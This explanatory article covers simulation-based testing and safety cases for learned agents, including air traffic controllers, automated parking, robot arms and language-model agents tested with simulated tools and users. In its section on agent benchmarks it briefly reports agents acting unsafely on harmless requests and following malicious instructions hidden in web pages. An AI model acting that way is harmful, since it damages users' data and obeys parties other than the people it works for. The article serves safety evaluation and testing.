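# Simulation-based testing and safety cases for learned AI agents

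## What does it mean to test an agent that has no specification?

Simulation-based testing means running a system in a simulator to find out how it behaves before anyone relies on it. A simulator is a program that stands in for the system's surroundings and responds to what the system does. Engineers have used simulators for decades to test aircraft, cars and power stations. Developers now also use them to test AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation, choose an action, observe the result and choose again. Examples include air traffic systems that turn aircraft away from each other, driving systems, and language models that work through tasks with software tools.

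Developers of a learned agent use data or rewards to train a policy instead of writing rules for choosing actions. A policy is a function that takes in what the agent observes and outputs an action. In engineering, a specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough that someone can check whether a system meets it. Developers can usually state a learned agent's goal and the outcomes it must avoid, but they have no document that gives the right action for each situation, which makes the agent difficult to test.

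The difficulty matters most where failure can hurt people. Developers have to provide assurance before such a system enters service. An international standard quoted by NCC Group (2026), a security and assurance firm, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. With ordinary software, much of that confidence comes from checking the program against its specification.

### A controller trained by reward

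Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained an agent small enough to describe in full. It steers two simulated aircraft along their routes through an invented block of airspace and must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart. Every six seconds, the interval between radar updates in the UK, the agent receives ten numbers. Four describe each aircraft: the turn it needs to reach the next point on its route, the turn to the point after that, its distance from the centre of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two give the direction and distance from one aircraft to the other. The agent then picks one of five actions, which are to turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or to do nothing.

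A small neural network makes the choice. After each step, the training program calculates a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which brought more reward than expected become more likely. The agent loses reward when an aircraft strays from its route, instructions follow each other too quickly, or the two aircraft are heading for a close pass. At the end of each half-hour run, it can receive bonuses, including one for issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft.

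The penalty for a close pass is (*d*/150 − 1) × exp(−(*m*/5)²), where *d* is the current distance between the aircraft and *m* is the closest distance the program predicts, both in nautical miles. If the aircraft are 60 miles apart, the penalty is −0.6 for a predicted collision, −0.22 for a predicted pass at 5 miles, the legal minimum, and practically zero for one at 15 miles. The developers doubled this term before adding it to the others, so the pass at 5 miles gets a penalty of −0.44 per step, while an aircraft 6 miles off the centre of its route gets −0.63. The close-pass penalty changes gradually around 5 miles, with no sudden increase when the predicted distance falls below the legal minimum. The developers chose the weights of the terms by trying different ones, and training looks for a policy that scores well under those weights.

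The trained policies sometimes behaved oddly. On a simpler task, with no penalty for frequent instructions and no need to keep the aircraft apart, the policy issued an average of 113 instructions per run and swung the aircraft left and right to stay close to the route. With the penalty, the average fell to 14.5. But putting a goal into the reward does not guarantee that the trained agent will meet it. On the harder task, Carvell and colleagues found that the aircraft came closer than 5 miles in one of 100 test runs, and in nine with a second policy trained with 37 possible actions instead of five. Even the better policy averaged 81 instructions per run, or about 41 per aircraft, despite the bonus for staying under 30.

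The developers could not have listed every acceptable action for every situation in advance. Even if they divided each of the ten inputs into only ten bands, they would face ten billion combinations. Many of those have several acceptable answers, and which is best depends on what the agent will do next. In one run, the policy sent one aircraft north and the other south, and they passed 18 miles apart. Other manoeuvres could also have kept them apart. A controller can still look at that run and approve it.

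### The conventional route to assurance

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identify a common core in the safety standards for aircraft, railway and car software. Engineers start from hazards, or conditions that can lead to an accident, such as brakes that release when they should not. They work out how the software could contribute to each hazard and write safety requirements to prevent it. As the design becomes more detailed, they break those requirements into smaller ones, which must preserve the original intent. They then use testing, expert review or mathematical proof to verify that the software satisfies the requirements. They also look for hazardous behaviour that the requirements missed. The more the software contributes to the risk, the more confidence the evidence has to provide.

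This chain can fail even when every requirement is written down. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had soundly required that the spoilers and thrust reversers work only on the ground, since either could be catastrophic in the air. Roughly, the software released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required the weight condition to be met. The crew had banked the aircraft for a crosswind and met a tailwind, so it touched down on one side, and on the wet runway the wheel skimmed over the water without spinning up. Neither condition was met, and the aircraft ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board.

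Hawkins and colleagues point out that the software met its specification. The mistake was in defining "on the ground" as a weight and a wheel speed. Investigators could find the mistake because someone had written that definition down.

### Where the chain breaks

For the trained controller, engineers can still turn the hazard, two aircraft too close together, into a requirement, 5 miles of separation. Breaking that requirement down is harder, because no part of the network corresponds to "two aircraft approaching head-on" in the way that a line of code could correspond to "weight on both wheels". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), also warns that the behaviour of data-driven systems in general may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and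 Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, reported on a seminar where safety and machine-learning specialists called it an open challenge to connect the meaning of a safety requirement, which may concern pedestrians, to its implementation in a network that receives pixels.

Verification becomes weaker as well. With the Airbus rule, a tester can try 11 tons and 13 tons and have good reason to think that 14 will behave like 13. The tester has much less reason to extrapolate this way with a learned function. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a vision system that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

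Analysts can look for hazardous behaviour in ordinary software by going through its design decisions and asking what might follow from each. They can do the same with the decisions a learned agent's designers make about its reward, inputs and training situations. But training determines the rest of the design, and developers mostly have to run the agent and watch what it does to find out the result.

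*The Safety of Autonomy* holds that autonomous systems do not overturn established safety principles, and that engineers need to supplement or revise their methods. That seems right, because nothing in the York principles depends on a human having written the code, but engineers lack a dependable way to carry some of them out. The seminar participants also saw a continuing role for formal proof around the learned part, in monitors and safety wrappers. For example, an engineer could write a complete specification for a program that blocks any turn predicted to bring two aircraft within 5 miles of each other. Proving that program correct would not show that the whole system is safe, because blocking a turn can itself be the wrong move.

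Standards bodies are still working on standards for agents trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, has listed a study of the gaps in its machine-learning standard when applied to reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers build it from. They took the definition from Carl Bergenhem and colleagues, whose 2015 paper *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* recommended closing the gap with more refinement steps.

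Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The surroundings, such as a city street, are too complex and changeable to describe completely. The system itself is complex and hard to predict. It also takes over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and ethical judgement, much of which nobody ever had to write down. Machine learning can produce behaviour that engineers cannot specify, but Burton and colleagues point out that developers who use it to avoid writing the specification must still show that the learned behaviour matches the intent.

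Trainee air traffic controllers in the UK, for example, must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Their instructors also expect them to give instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no others followed. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas et al., 2026) describes a test in which instructors graded two computer agents on simulated exercises from the trainee course. Neither agent let aircraft get closer than the rule allows, but both failed on safety because the instructors found repeated cases in which the agent had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart.

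Neither of those agents learned from a reward. One followed hand-written rules based on interviews with experts, and the other used optimisation to search for good flight plans, so learning is not the only source of the gap. The result still shows the risk of a careless reward, because one that penalised only actual losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score. The two-aircraft controller's reward is better in this respect, since its penalty depends on where the aircraft will pass if they continue as they are.

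Developers can also narrow the gap by declaring a limited operating domain, the conditions in which the agent is meant to work. For a car, this might be certain stretches of motorway in good weather, with no overtaking. A smaller domain is easier to describe and test, but it makes the car less useful.

### Specified, constrained and unanticipated behaviour

Discussions of whether an agent "behaves correctly" often run together three different things.

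When behaviour is specified, as with the Airbus spoilers, a rule states what the system must do in a given condition. A tester creates that condition and compares the system's response with the rule.

Behaviour is outcome-constrained when only its results are restricted. The two aircraft must stay 5 miles apart and leave the airspace at the right place, and any sequence of turns that achieves this is acceptable. Most of what the trained controller does is outcome-constrained. To test it, developers need a test oracle, which is the rule, program or person that decides whether a run passed or failed. A short program can measure the distance between two aircraft, but it took trained instructors to judge whether a controller had ensured their separation.

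Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour that nobody thought of when writing the requirements, the reward or the tests. It may be harmless or even clever, but it may also pass every existing check because nobody wrote one for it. Hand-written software can behave this way too. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot activity. One of its accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. But a restart erased the record of the fault, so when a second accelerometer failed, the software started using the first one again. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned safely to Perth.

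Learned agents differ in how their faults are repaired. Once engineers understood the accelerometer fault, they could trace it to a particular design decision. The developers of the two-aircraft controller could also see why a policy with no penalty for frequent instructions would issue so many, but they fixed this by changing the reward and training again. Retraining produces a new policy, which may differ from the old one in situations unrelated to the original problem, so test results for the old policy can't be assumed to hold for the new one.

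### Why developers turn to simulation

Such a controller could not be trained in real air traffic. Its main training run lasted 30 million steps of six seconds each, which amounts to nearly six years of traffic, and a server completed it in about 60 hours. The unfinished agent also made mistakes during much of that training. Even the finished policy brought the aircraft too close once in 100 runs, which would be unacceptable with passengers on board.

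Real-world trials are still necessary at some point, but they are a poor way to look for rare failures. The rarer a failure is, the more flying or driving it takes to see one. Some failures also need a particular combination of circumstances. The Warsaw accident required an unexpected tailwind, a banked landing and a very wet runway. A test team cannot arrange that weather, but it can simulate the combination, vary it slightly, and repeat it after every change to the agent.

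A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system, updated with data from that system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the airspace where aircraft cruise between airports. The twin comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about a possible future trial, it incorporates data from more than 20 million flights. The two-aircraft controller trained on the same software, but in an invented sector, so its results are not about any real airspace.

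Developers bring such results together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The use and setting limit what the evidence can support. The results for the two-aircraft controller still support only the narrow claim that it kept two aircraft of the same type, at the same height, 5 miles apart in 99 of 100 simulated runs in one invented sector.

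## How does a simulated test work?

Each of the two-aircraft controller's 100 runs was a closed-loop test, meaning the agent's actions changed what it observed next. When the controller turned an aircraft left, the simulator moved that aircraft along its new heading, and the next ten numbers the controller received reflected the turn. Tests of cars, robot arms and language-model agents work the same way.

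### One run from start to verdict

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a platform for testing automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out at the entrance and the car parks itself. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images, and other programs plan a path, follow it and brake in an emergency.

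The testers first choose a scenario. In one they used, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars. The nearer one hides the other from the car's camera, and the hidden one then steps into the car's lane. The operating domain limits the scenario to lanes free of snow and ice and to car speeds of at most 2.8 metres per second, or about 10 km/h. Within those limits, the testers pick numbers, such as when each pedestrian sets off, and each set of numbers makes a separate test. The simulator then puts the car and the pedestrians in their starting positions.

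In each cycle, the simulator draws what the camera would see, and the network turns the image into a list of objects and their positions. The planning programs set a speed and a steering angle, and a model of the car's dynamics calculates where the car goes. The simulator then moves the pedestrians and repeats the cycle until the car parks, hits something or runs out of time. Small delays in detection lengthen the stopping distance. Esen and Liao require emergency braking of at least 7 m/s², which stops the car from top speed in 0.56 metres, but the car travels another 0.28 metres for every tenth of a second that the network takes to detect the pedestrian.

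The platform records the run. Because the simulator holds the true position of every pedestrian, testers can check the network's detections against those positions, which is much harder on a real street. Finally, the test oracle applies the safety goal that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving. A car passes if it stops in time, even if a pedestrian then walks into it.

### Replaying a recording

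Testers could instead feed the system a recording of a real drive. This is cheaper, and it works well for testing perception, because the right answer to "where is the pedestrian?" does not depend on what the car does next. But it is a poor test of driving, because the recording does not respond to the agent. If the agent brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the next frame still shows the view from a car that has not braked yet. Steering errors also don't build up, because every frame shows the view from the human driver's position.

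*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five driving planners in closed loop. Each planner received the last two seconds of motion and planned the next six. Half a second later it planned again from wherever the cars had ended up, so a series of plans that each looked reasonable could still end in a crash.

A test can also be closed-loop for the agent but open-loop for the other traffic. If the surrounding cars follow recorded paths, one of them may rear-end a test car that brakes sooner than the recorded driver did. The oracle then reports a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. Peng and colleagues say their simulator needs more reactive traffic, among other improvements.

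### How much of the real system takes part

Engineers distinguish four levels of test by how much of the finished product each one includes. In model-in-the-loop testing, they connect a design model of the controller to a simulated vehicle. Software-in-the-loop testing uses the actual program, running on an ordinary computer. For hardware-in-the-loop testing, they install the program on the computer that will go into the vehicle and send simulated sensor signals through its real connectors. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a complete vehicle drives on a track or rollers while the simulator adds pedestrians and traffic to its sensor data.

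The first two levels can run faster than real time and in thousands of copies at once. The last two are slower and more expensive, but they can reveal late signals, overloaded processors and faulty connections. They matter especially for learned agents because developers often compress a network to fit the vehicle's computer, which slightly changes its policy.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave them the prototypes as compiled programs whose inner workings they could not see. They ran these programs inside simulated aircraft, a setup known as software in the loop.

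### Deciding whether a run passed

The most direct way for an oracle to judge a run is to check the outcome, such as whether the cars collided, whether the aircraft came too close, or whether a software agent deleted data it should have kept. A short program can do this by comparing positions or files, but the result depends on a threshold. Lee and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so aircraft that passed 510 feet apart horizontally counted as safe. An outcome check also misses any harm that the simulator does not model. It passes runs that ended well by luck, and it would have passed the two air traffic agents that the instructors failed.

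Testers can also compare the agent with a reference, such as an expert controller or a model of a careful driver. This helps when some failures are unavoidable, such as crashes that no careful driver could have prevented. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They searched 2,700 simulated encounters for cases in which only ACAS X failed, and found 28 near-collisions from 10 of the encounters. A search for cases in which only TCAS failed found 39, from 22 encounters. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts pilots later, which also reduces unnecessary alerts. This kind of comparison can't reveal a fault that both systems share, and it can penalise an agent for acting differently but equally well.

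Metamorphic testing checks a property that should hold across related runs, so testers don't need to know the right answer for each run. If a tester mirrors a two-aircraft encounter from left to right, for example, the controller should still keep the aircraft apart. According to *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool for policies trained by reinforcement learning, testers typically create the related run by altering what the agent observes. An agent that fails in both runs can still pass the test, because it is consistent. The property may also be wrong, as when mirroring a road scene puts the car on the wrong side of the road.

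Finally, a language model can read the record of a run and grade it, which is useful where the standard is hard to program, such as whether an agent should have asked before sending an email. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite R-Judge, a 2024 benchmark that tested whether models could recognise risks in 569 records of agents at work. GPT-4o was right 74.4% of the time, and most of the other models did little better than chance. Newer models may well do better, but testers need to check a grader against human judgements before they rely on it. Peng and colleagues used ordinary programs to measure crashes and braking, and used a model only to suggest, from those measurements, why each planner had failed.

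### Where the scenarios come from

An oracle can evaluate only the runs testers give it, so the choice of scenarios matters as much as the verdict. Experts can write scenarios by hand, as Esen and Liao did with their two pedestrians. Each scenario then has a clear purpose, but the set covers only dangers the experts thought of. In *PCASim*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of scenarios built from hand-written traffic rules.

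Scenarios reconstructed from logs are realistic, but ordinary driving contains few dangerous moments. Peng and colleagues modified 1,000 recorded city scenes, each 20 seconds long, to make them more dangerous. For each scene, a model that reads both images and text picks a vehicle that might plausibly cause a crash. The program then looks up a similar real crash and steers the simulated vehicle towards the same pattern of movement. This produced over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst of the five planners grew from 0.08 in the original scenes to 0.58 in the new ones. Because the recordings contained many cars in adjacent lanes, lane-change crashes were more common in the new scenes than in real crash data.

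A third source is a statistical model of ordinary conditions, from which testers draw scenarios at random. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built one from radar records of the whole US airspace. In nearly six million simulated encounters drawn from this model, aircraft with TCAS had a near mid-air collision in 2.2 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.7 for ACAS X. Because situations appear in the samples roughly as often as they do in ordinary conditions, testers can estimate a failure rate, though rare failures take a very large number of runs to measure.

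The last option is for a program to search for scenarios that make the agent fail. This finds failures much faster, but the scenarios can be unrealistic. Peng and colleagues found that in scenarios from two earlier generators, the other car mostly kept accelerating into the collision, whereas real drivers brake. Emergency reactions made up 32% of the run-up to real crashes and 22% in the scenarios from their own method. When they removed the real crash records from that method, the share fell to 12%. Zhang and colleagues write that such adversarial methods are also often inefficient and tend to produce scenarios with little variety.

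### Adaptive stress testing

A driver who is free to do anything can make almost any other car crash by swerving into it at the last moment, so Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure. Their method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls disturbances in the simulator, such as wind, sensor noise or other people's actions. The system under test does not change.

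In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances were the pilots' movements when they were not following an instruction. A search began with two aircraft in positions drawn from the radar-based model. Each simulated second, the adversary chose a random seed, a number that fixes the outcome of the simulator's random draws. The simulator used the seed to draw the pilots' next movements and advanced the aircraft. It then returned how likely those movements were, how close the aircraft had come, and whether they had nearly collided.

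The adversary's reward has three cases:

- at each step before the end, log *p*, where *p* is the likelihood of the disturbance at that step;
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus;
- at the end of a run without one, −*d*, where *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft.

Until the search finds a failure, the distance term guides it by scoring near misses better than wide ones. After that, only the likelihood term can improve the score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the most likely failure has the highest total. For example, a failure that needs two movements, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a total of −4.6. This is a better score than the −6.9 for a failure that needs a single movement with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

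The search builds a tree of seeds. At each point it either tries a new seed or returns to an earlier one with a high value of *Q* + *c*√(log *N*/*n*). Here *Q* is the average reward after choosing that seed, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to that point in the tree, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term is larger for seeds the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new point in the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages. Because the same seeds always produce the same run, the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying them, even though it has no access to the internal state of ACAS X. Replaying the seeds also lets engineers reproduce each failure exactly.

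Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 encounters and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found no near-collisions. In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Searches with three aircraft found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same climb instruction and stayed at similar heights. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs.

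The 18% is the search's success rate, not a collision rate. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. "Most likely" means most likely according to the simulator's model of pilots. Lee and colleagues think that some of the sudden manoeuvres they found are even rarer than that model predicts, because it leaves out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive. The method can also be applied to learned agents, because it does not require knowing how the system makes decisions. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships, with disturbances such as weather and sensor noise.

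### Injecting faults into a robot's world

Adaptive stress testing uses the result of each run to choose the next. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the whole list of tests in advance, so the researchers can say exactly which faults they tried. It tests learned policies for robot arms in three stages.

In the first stage, the program generates the tests. Tian and colleagues collected 107 reports of hazards and failures from 15 papers and sorted them into categories such as unsafe contact and dropped objects. They linked these categories to eight faults that a simulator can inject. The faults include hiding the target from the camera, swapping two objects in the written instruction, changing an object's friction, delaying one arm, and making one arm let go before the other has a grip. The program discards faults that make no sense for a given task.

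The second stage runs each test and confirms that the fault occurred. In the third stage, an oracle checks the whole run against safety rules, separately from whether the robot finished its task. The oracle also checks whether the policy encountered the intended danger, since a robot that stalls early never reaches the handover that the test was meant to disrupt.

Tian and colleagues tried this on six tasks, such as passing a block between two arms and opening a microwave door, with two policies, only one of which takes written instructions. EAST produced 515 valid runs from a budget of 600 tests. The policy encountered the intended danger in 392 of them and broke a safety rule in 182. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a violation, so a test of task success alone would have passed them.

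In one of these runs, the instruction "place the container on the plate" became "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong position but eventually completed the original task. The oracle counts a release as a violation if the container is more than 5 cm off centre horizontally or 3 cm vertically. This threshold is easy to check, but whether such a release is dangerous depends on what the container holds. In a preliminary experiment, early release during a handover led to a violation in all 200 tests of that fault, which suggests that the fault reveals little about how policies differ.

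With the same budget, random sampling from the permitted faults found more failures than EAST. It produced 197 violations and 39 distinct kinds of failure, compared with 27 kinds for EAST. But EAST covered more combinations of task, policy and fault. In each of five repetitions, it generated tests for all 74 possible combinations and obtained valid results for 63, while random sampling reached 59 to 63 and obtained valid results for 53 to 59. EAST is therefore more useful to a developer who must show what was tested than to one who wants to find as many bugs as possible. Tian and colleagues call their simulator a digital twin, but they ran these experiments entirely in simulation and leave tests on physical robots to future work.

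### When another model plays the tools and the users

Tests of language-model agents have the same parts. The scenario is a user's request and the starting contents of files, inboxes or accounts. The agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends email, and reads the text they return. The simulator therefore has to produce believable replies from the tools, and often from the user.

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second language model to simulate the tools, so testers do not have to build each one. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the user's request in a ToolEmu test is harmless but leaves out something important. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear out old files without saying which ones count as old. In the adversarial version, the second model also receives a description of what is missing and what could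 go wrong, and it invents circumstances in which a careless assumption causes damage. The second model then plays much the same role as the adversary in adaptive stress testing, but without a measure of how likely those circumstances are.

Li and colleagues report that even the safest agent in the ToolEmu tests failed 23.9% of the time, and that 68.8% of the failures the tests identified were real-world risks.

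Later work gives the simulated tools firmer rules. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests 12 models, gives each tool a written specification of its inputs, its level of risk and, for risky tools, the event that counts as harm. A Python program handles the calls and records the unsafe ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) starts simulated and real tools from the same state and compares their replies. On two measures of text similarity, simulated tools built from observed behaviour gave replies about three times as similar to the real ones as tools built from documentation alone did. The tools built from documentation tended to return generic error messages.

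*DeepStress* (2026) simulates a search engine to test research agents. The experimenter sets how likely a document is to have each of several properties that affect its reliability. For every query, the program draws a combination of properties and generates a document to match. A fixed set of documents would not work as well, because different agents search for different things. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI also uses a language model to simulate tools.

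Other testers use real tools in a sealed environment. Li and colleagues consider OpenAgentSafety, a 2026 benchmark by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the most realistic of the 40 they surveyed. It has 356 tasks with a working command line, web browser and messaging system. Even when the requests were harmless, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where they could. These figures can't be compared directly with ToolEmu's 23.9%, because the models and tasks were different.

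Simulated users add their own errors to a test. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared them with people from four countries on customer-service tasks for an online shop. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares 451 real users with 31 simulated ones, found a more one-sided error, with simulated users making the tasks easier and giving uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. The automatic pass-or-fail scores also had little relation to how good people thought the service was.

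The choice of test can change which agent looks safest. Li and colleagues ranked 12 models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they don't agree at all. They got 0.10, no more agreement than chance would produce. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. But a good score on one of these benchmarks gives a developer little basis for claiming that an agent is safe in general.

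## How is a digital twin built and kept accurate?

The two-aircraft controller trained in an invented sector, so nobody can check whether its simulated traffic moved as real traffic would. A digital twin models real airspace, and its developers keep supplying it with recorded traffic, so they can compare its predictions with what the aircraft did.

Developers can update a twin by loading the latest radar positions, which changes the situation it simulates. They can also refit its model of how aircraft descend, but this changes the simulator itself, so they have to measure its accuracy again.

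Project Bluebird's twin covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. Controllers there work in 32 sectors, which they combine or split as traffic changes. The twin has flight records from 2016 onwards and, more recently, a live feed. It simplifies the lower airspace around London's airports.

### From radar to a simulated flight

A tracking system combines signals from several radars and the aircraft themselves to give each aircraft's position, height, heading and speed about every six seconds. NATS's traffic management system supplies the flight plans, the agreements on how aircraft pass between sectors, and the clearances (controllers' instructions to pilots). Wind data for past days come from an hourly reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The twin moves the aircraft with a "true" wind, but an agent has only a forecast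 and, like a human controller, doesn't know the exact wind.

The records contain errors that would make a simulation inaccurate. For example, the source system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would send a simulated aircraft down too early. Checking the radio recordings of millions of flights would take too long, so the developers use radar to measure how long each aircraft waited before descending, and relabel the clearance.

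The user then chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and the twin replays recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the twin stops following the record and calculates the aircraft's movements from the agent's clearances. A simple program simulates the pilot, carrying out each clearance after a realistic delay. The test is therefore closed-loop inside the simulated sectors, but the replayed traffic outside them does not react to the agent.

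To calculate a climb or descent, the twin starts from the Base of Aircraft Data, or BADA, a standard model maintained by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, its main equation is:

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × *f*

Thrust minus drag is the force available to speed the aircraft up or make it climb, and *f* is the share of the resulting energy that goes into height. If drag exceeds thrust, the difference is negative and the aircraft descends. BADA has one set of values for each aircraft type, so it predicts the same descent from a given height for every aircraft of that type.

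Bluebird's developers replaced some of those values with functions learned from past flights. In a descent, the drag at height *h* is:

*D*(*h*) = *μ*(*h*) + *α*₁*φ*₁(*h*) + *α*₂*φ*₂(*h*) + …

Here *μ* is the average drag at that height. Each *φ* is a typical way that real flights differed from the average, and each *α* is a weight that sets how strongly one flight follows that pattern. Airspeed has a similar formula. For each aircraft type, the developers fit a probability distribution to the weights found in past flights. To simulate a new flight, the twin draws a set of weights from that distribution, puts the resulting drag and airspeed into the BADA equation, and calculates the path. Each draw gives a different plausible flight. With all the weights at zero, the twin gives a single average prediction, which controllers or agents can use for planning.

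### Why one prediction is not enough

Two Boeing 737s can receive the same clearance at the same height and still descend differently, because one is heavier, its pilot responds later, or its airline prefers a different speed. Controllers don't usually know these details. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* gives two reasons to simulate this variation. An agent trained on identical, noise-free flights may learn those exact paths and do badly with real traffic. Safety tests also need to include aircraft that climb unusually slowly or respond unusually late, because an instruction that works for the average aircraft may fail for them.

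The distribution can also prevent false alarms. In *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026) looked for pairs of aircraft that a controller needs to watch. An existing method flagged any pair whose planned height ranges overlapped, which produced a great many pairs in sectors full of climbing and descending aircraft. They instead used the twin to predict the range of heights each aircraft might plausibly reach in the next few minutes. In one example, two aircraft had crossing tracks and overlapping planned heights, but the predicted ranges showed that they would stay well apart vertically.

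The twin's distributions describe aircraft types, not individual aircraft. If radar shows that a particular 737 is climbing slowly, the model does not yet use that information to narrow its prediction.

### How accurate is it?

The developers compared the twin's average predictions with BADA's for 737-800s descending during one week in July 2019. The 737-800 is the most common aircraft in this airspace, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. The twin's average error was 27% lower than BADA's for airspeed (16.8 knots compared with 23.0) and 44% lower for rate of descent (566 feet per minute compared with 1,009).

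BADA is an easy baseline to beat because nobody tuned it to London traffic. The test week also falls within the three months of 2019 that the model was trained on, so the result is weak evidence about other seasons or later years. If the remaining error of 566 feet per minute lasted for two minutes, the aircraft would be off its predicted height by more than the required vertical separation of 1,000 feet.

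The developers also checked whether simulated descents varied as much as real ones, using recorded flights held out of training. One measure was the time an aircraft took to finish its descent. The shares of simulated and real aircraft that had finished by any given time differed by at most 15.8 percentage points. To make the two distributions match, the simulated times would have to shift by about 32 seconds on average.

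The twin also simulates the Basic Training course that NATS gives to new controllers. The course takes place in a fictional sector named Medway on the training college's simulator, so the developers had to reproduce that simulator, including its simpler aircraft model, rather than match real flights. They took logs of trainees working through 31 practice exercises, issued the same clearances at the same times in the twin, and compared the aircraft positions with those in the logs every six seconds.

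Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, below which an error was unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors for all 31 exercises were well below both limits. Carvell and colleagues repeated the check on the three exam exercises they used to assess agents:

| Exam exercise | Trainee runs | Average horizontal error (nautical miles) | Average vertical error (feet) | Aircraft within the limits |
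|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 | 32 | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 | 37 | 92.1% |

The third exercise had the smallest average horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits, so looking only at the averages would have missed a problem. The team checked those aircraft by hand to make sure the errors had not created or removed a conflict. This was sensible because each limit is half the required separation. Two aircraft with errors of 2.5 miles in opposite directions could appear 5 miles apart when they were about to meet.

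### How have the agents done?

Hawk, the rules-based agent, and Falcon, the optimisation-based agent, both failed on safety. In January 2025 each controlled three half-hour exam exercises while instructors watched. A certified assessor then graded each agent as satisfactory or unsatisfactory in four areas, and it needed a satisfactory grade in all four to pass. The developers revised Hawk and entered it again in August.

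| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

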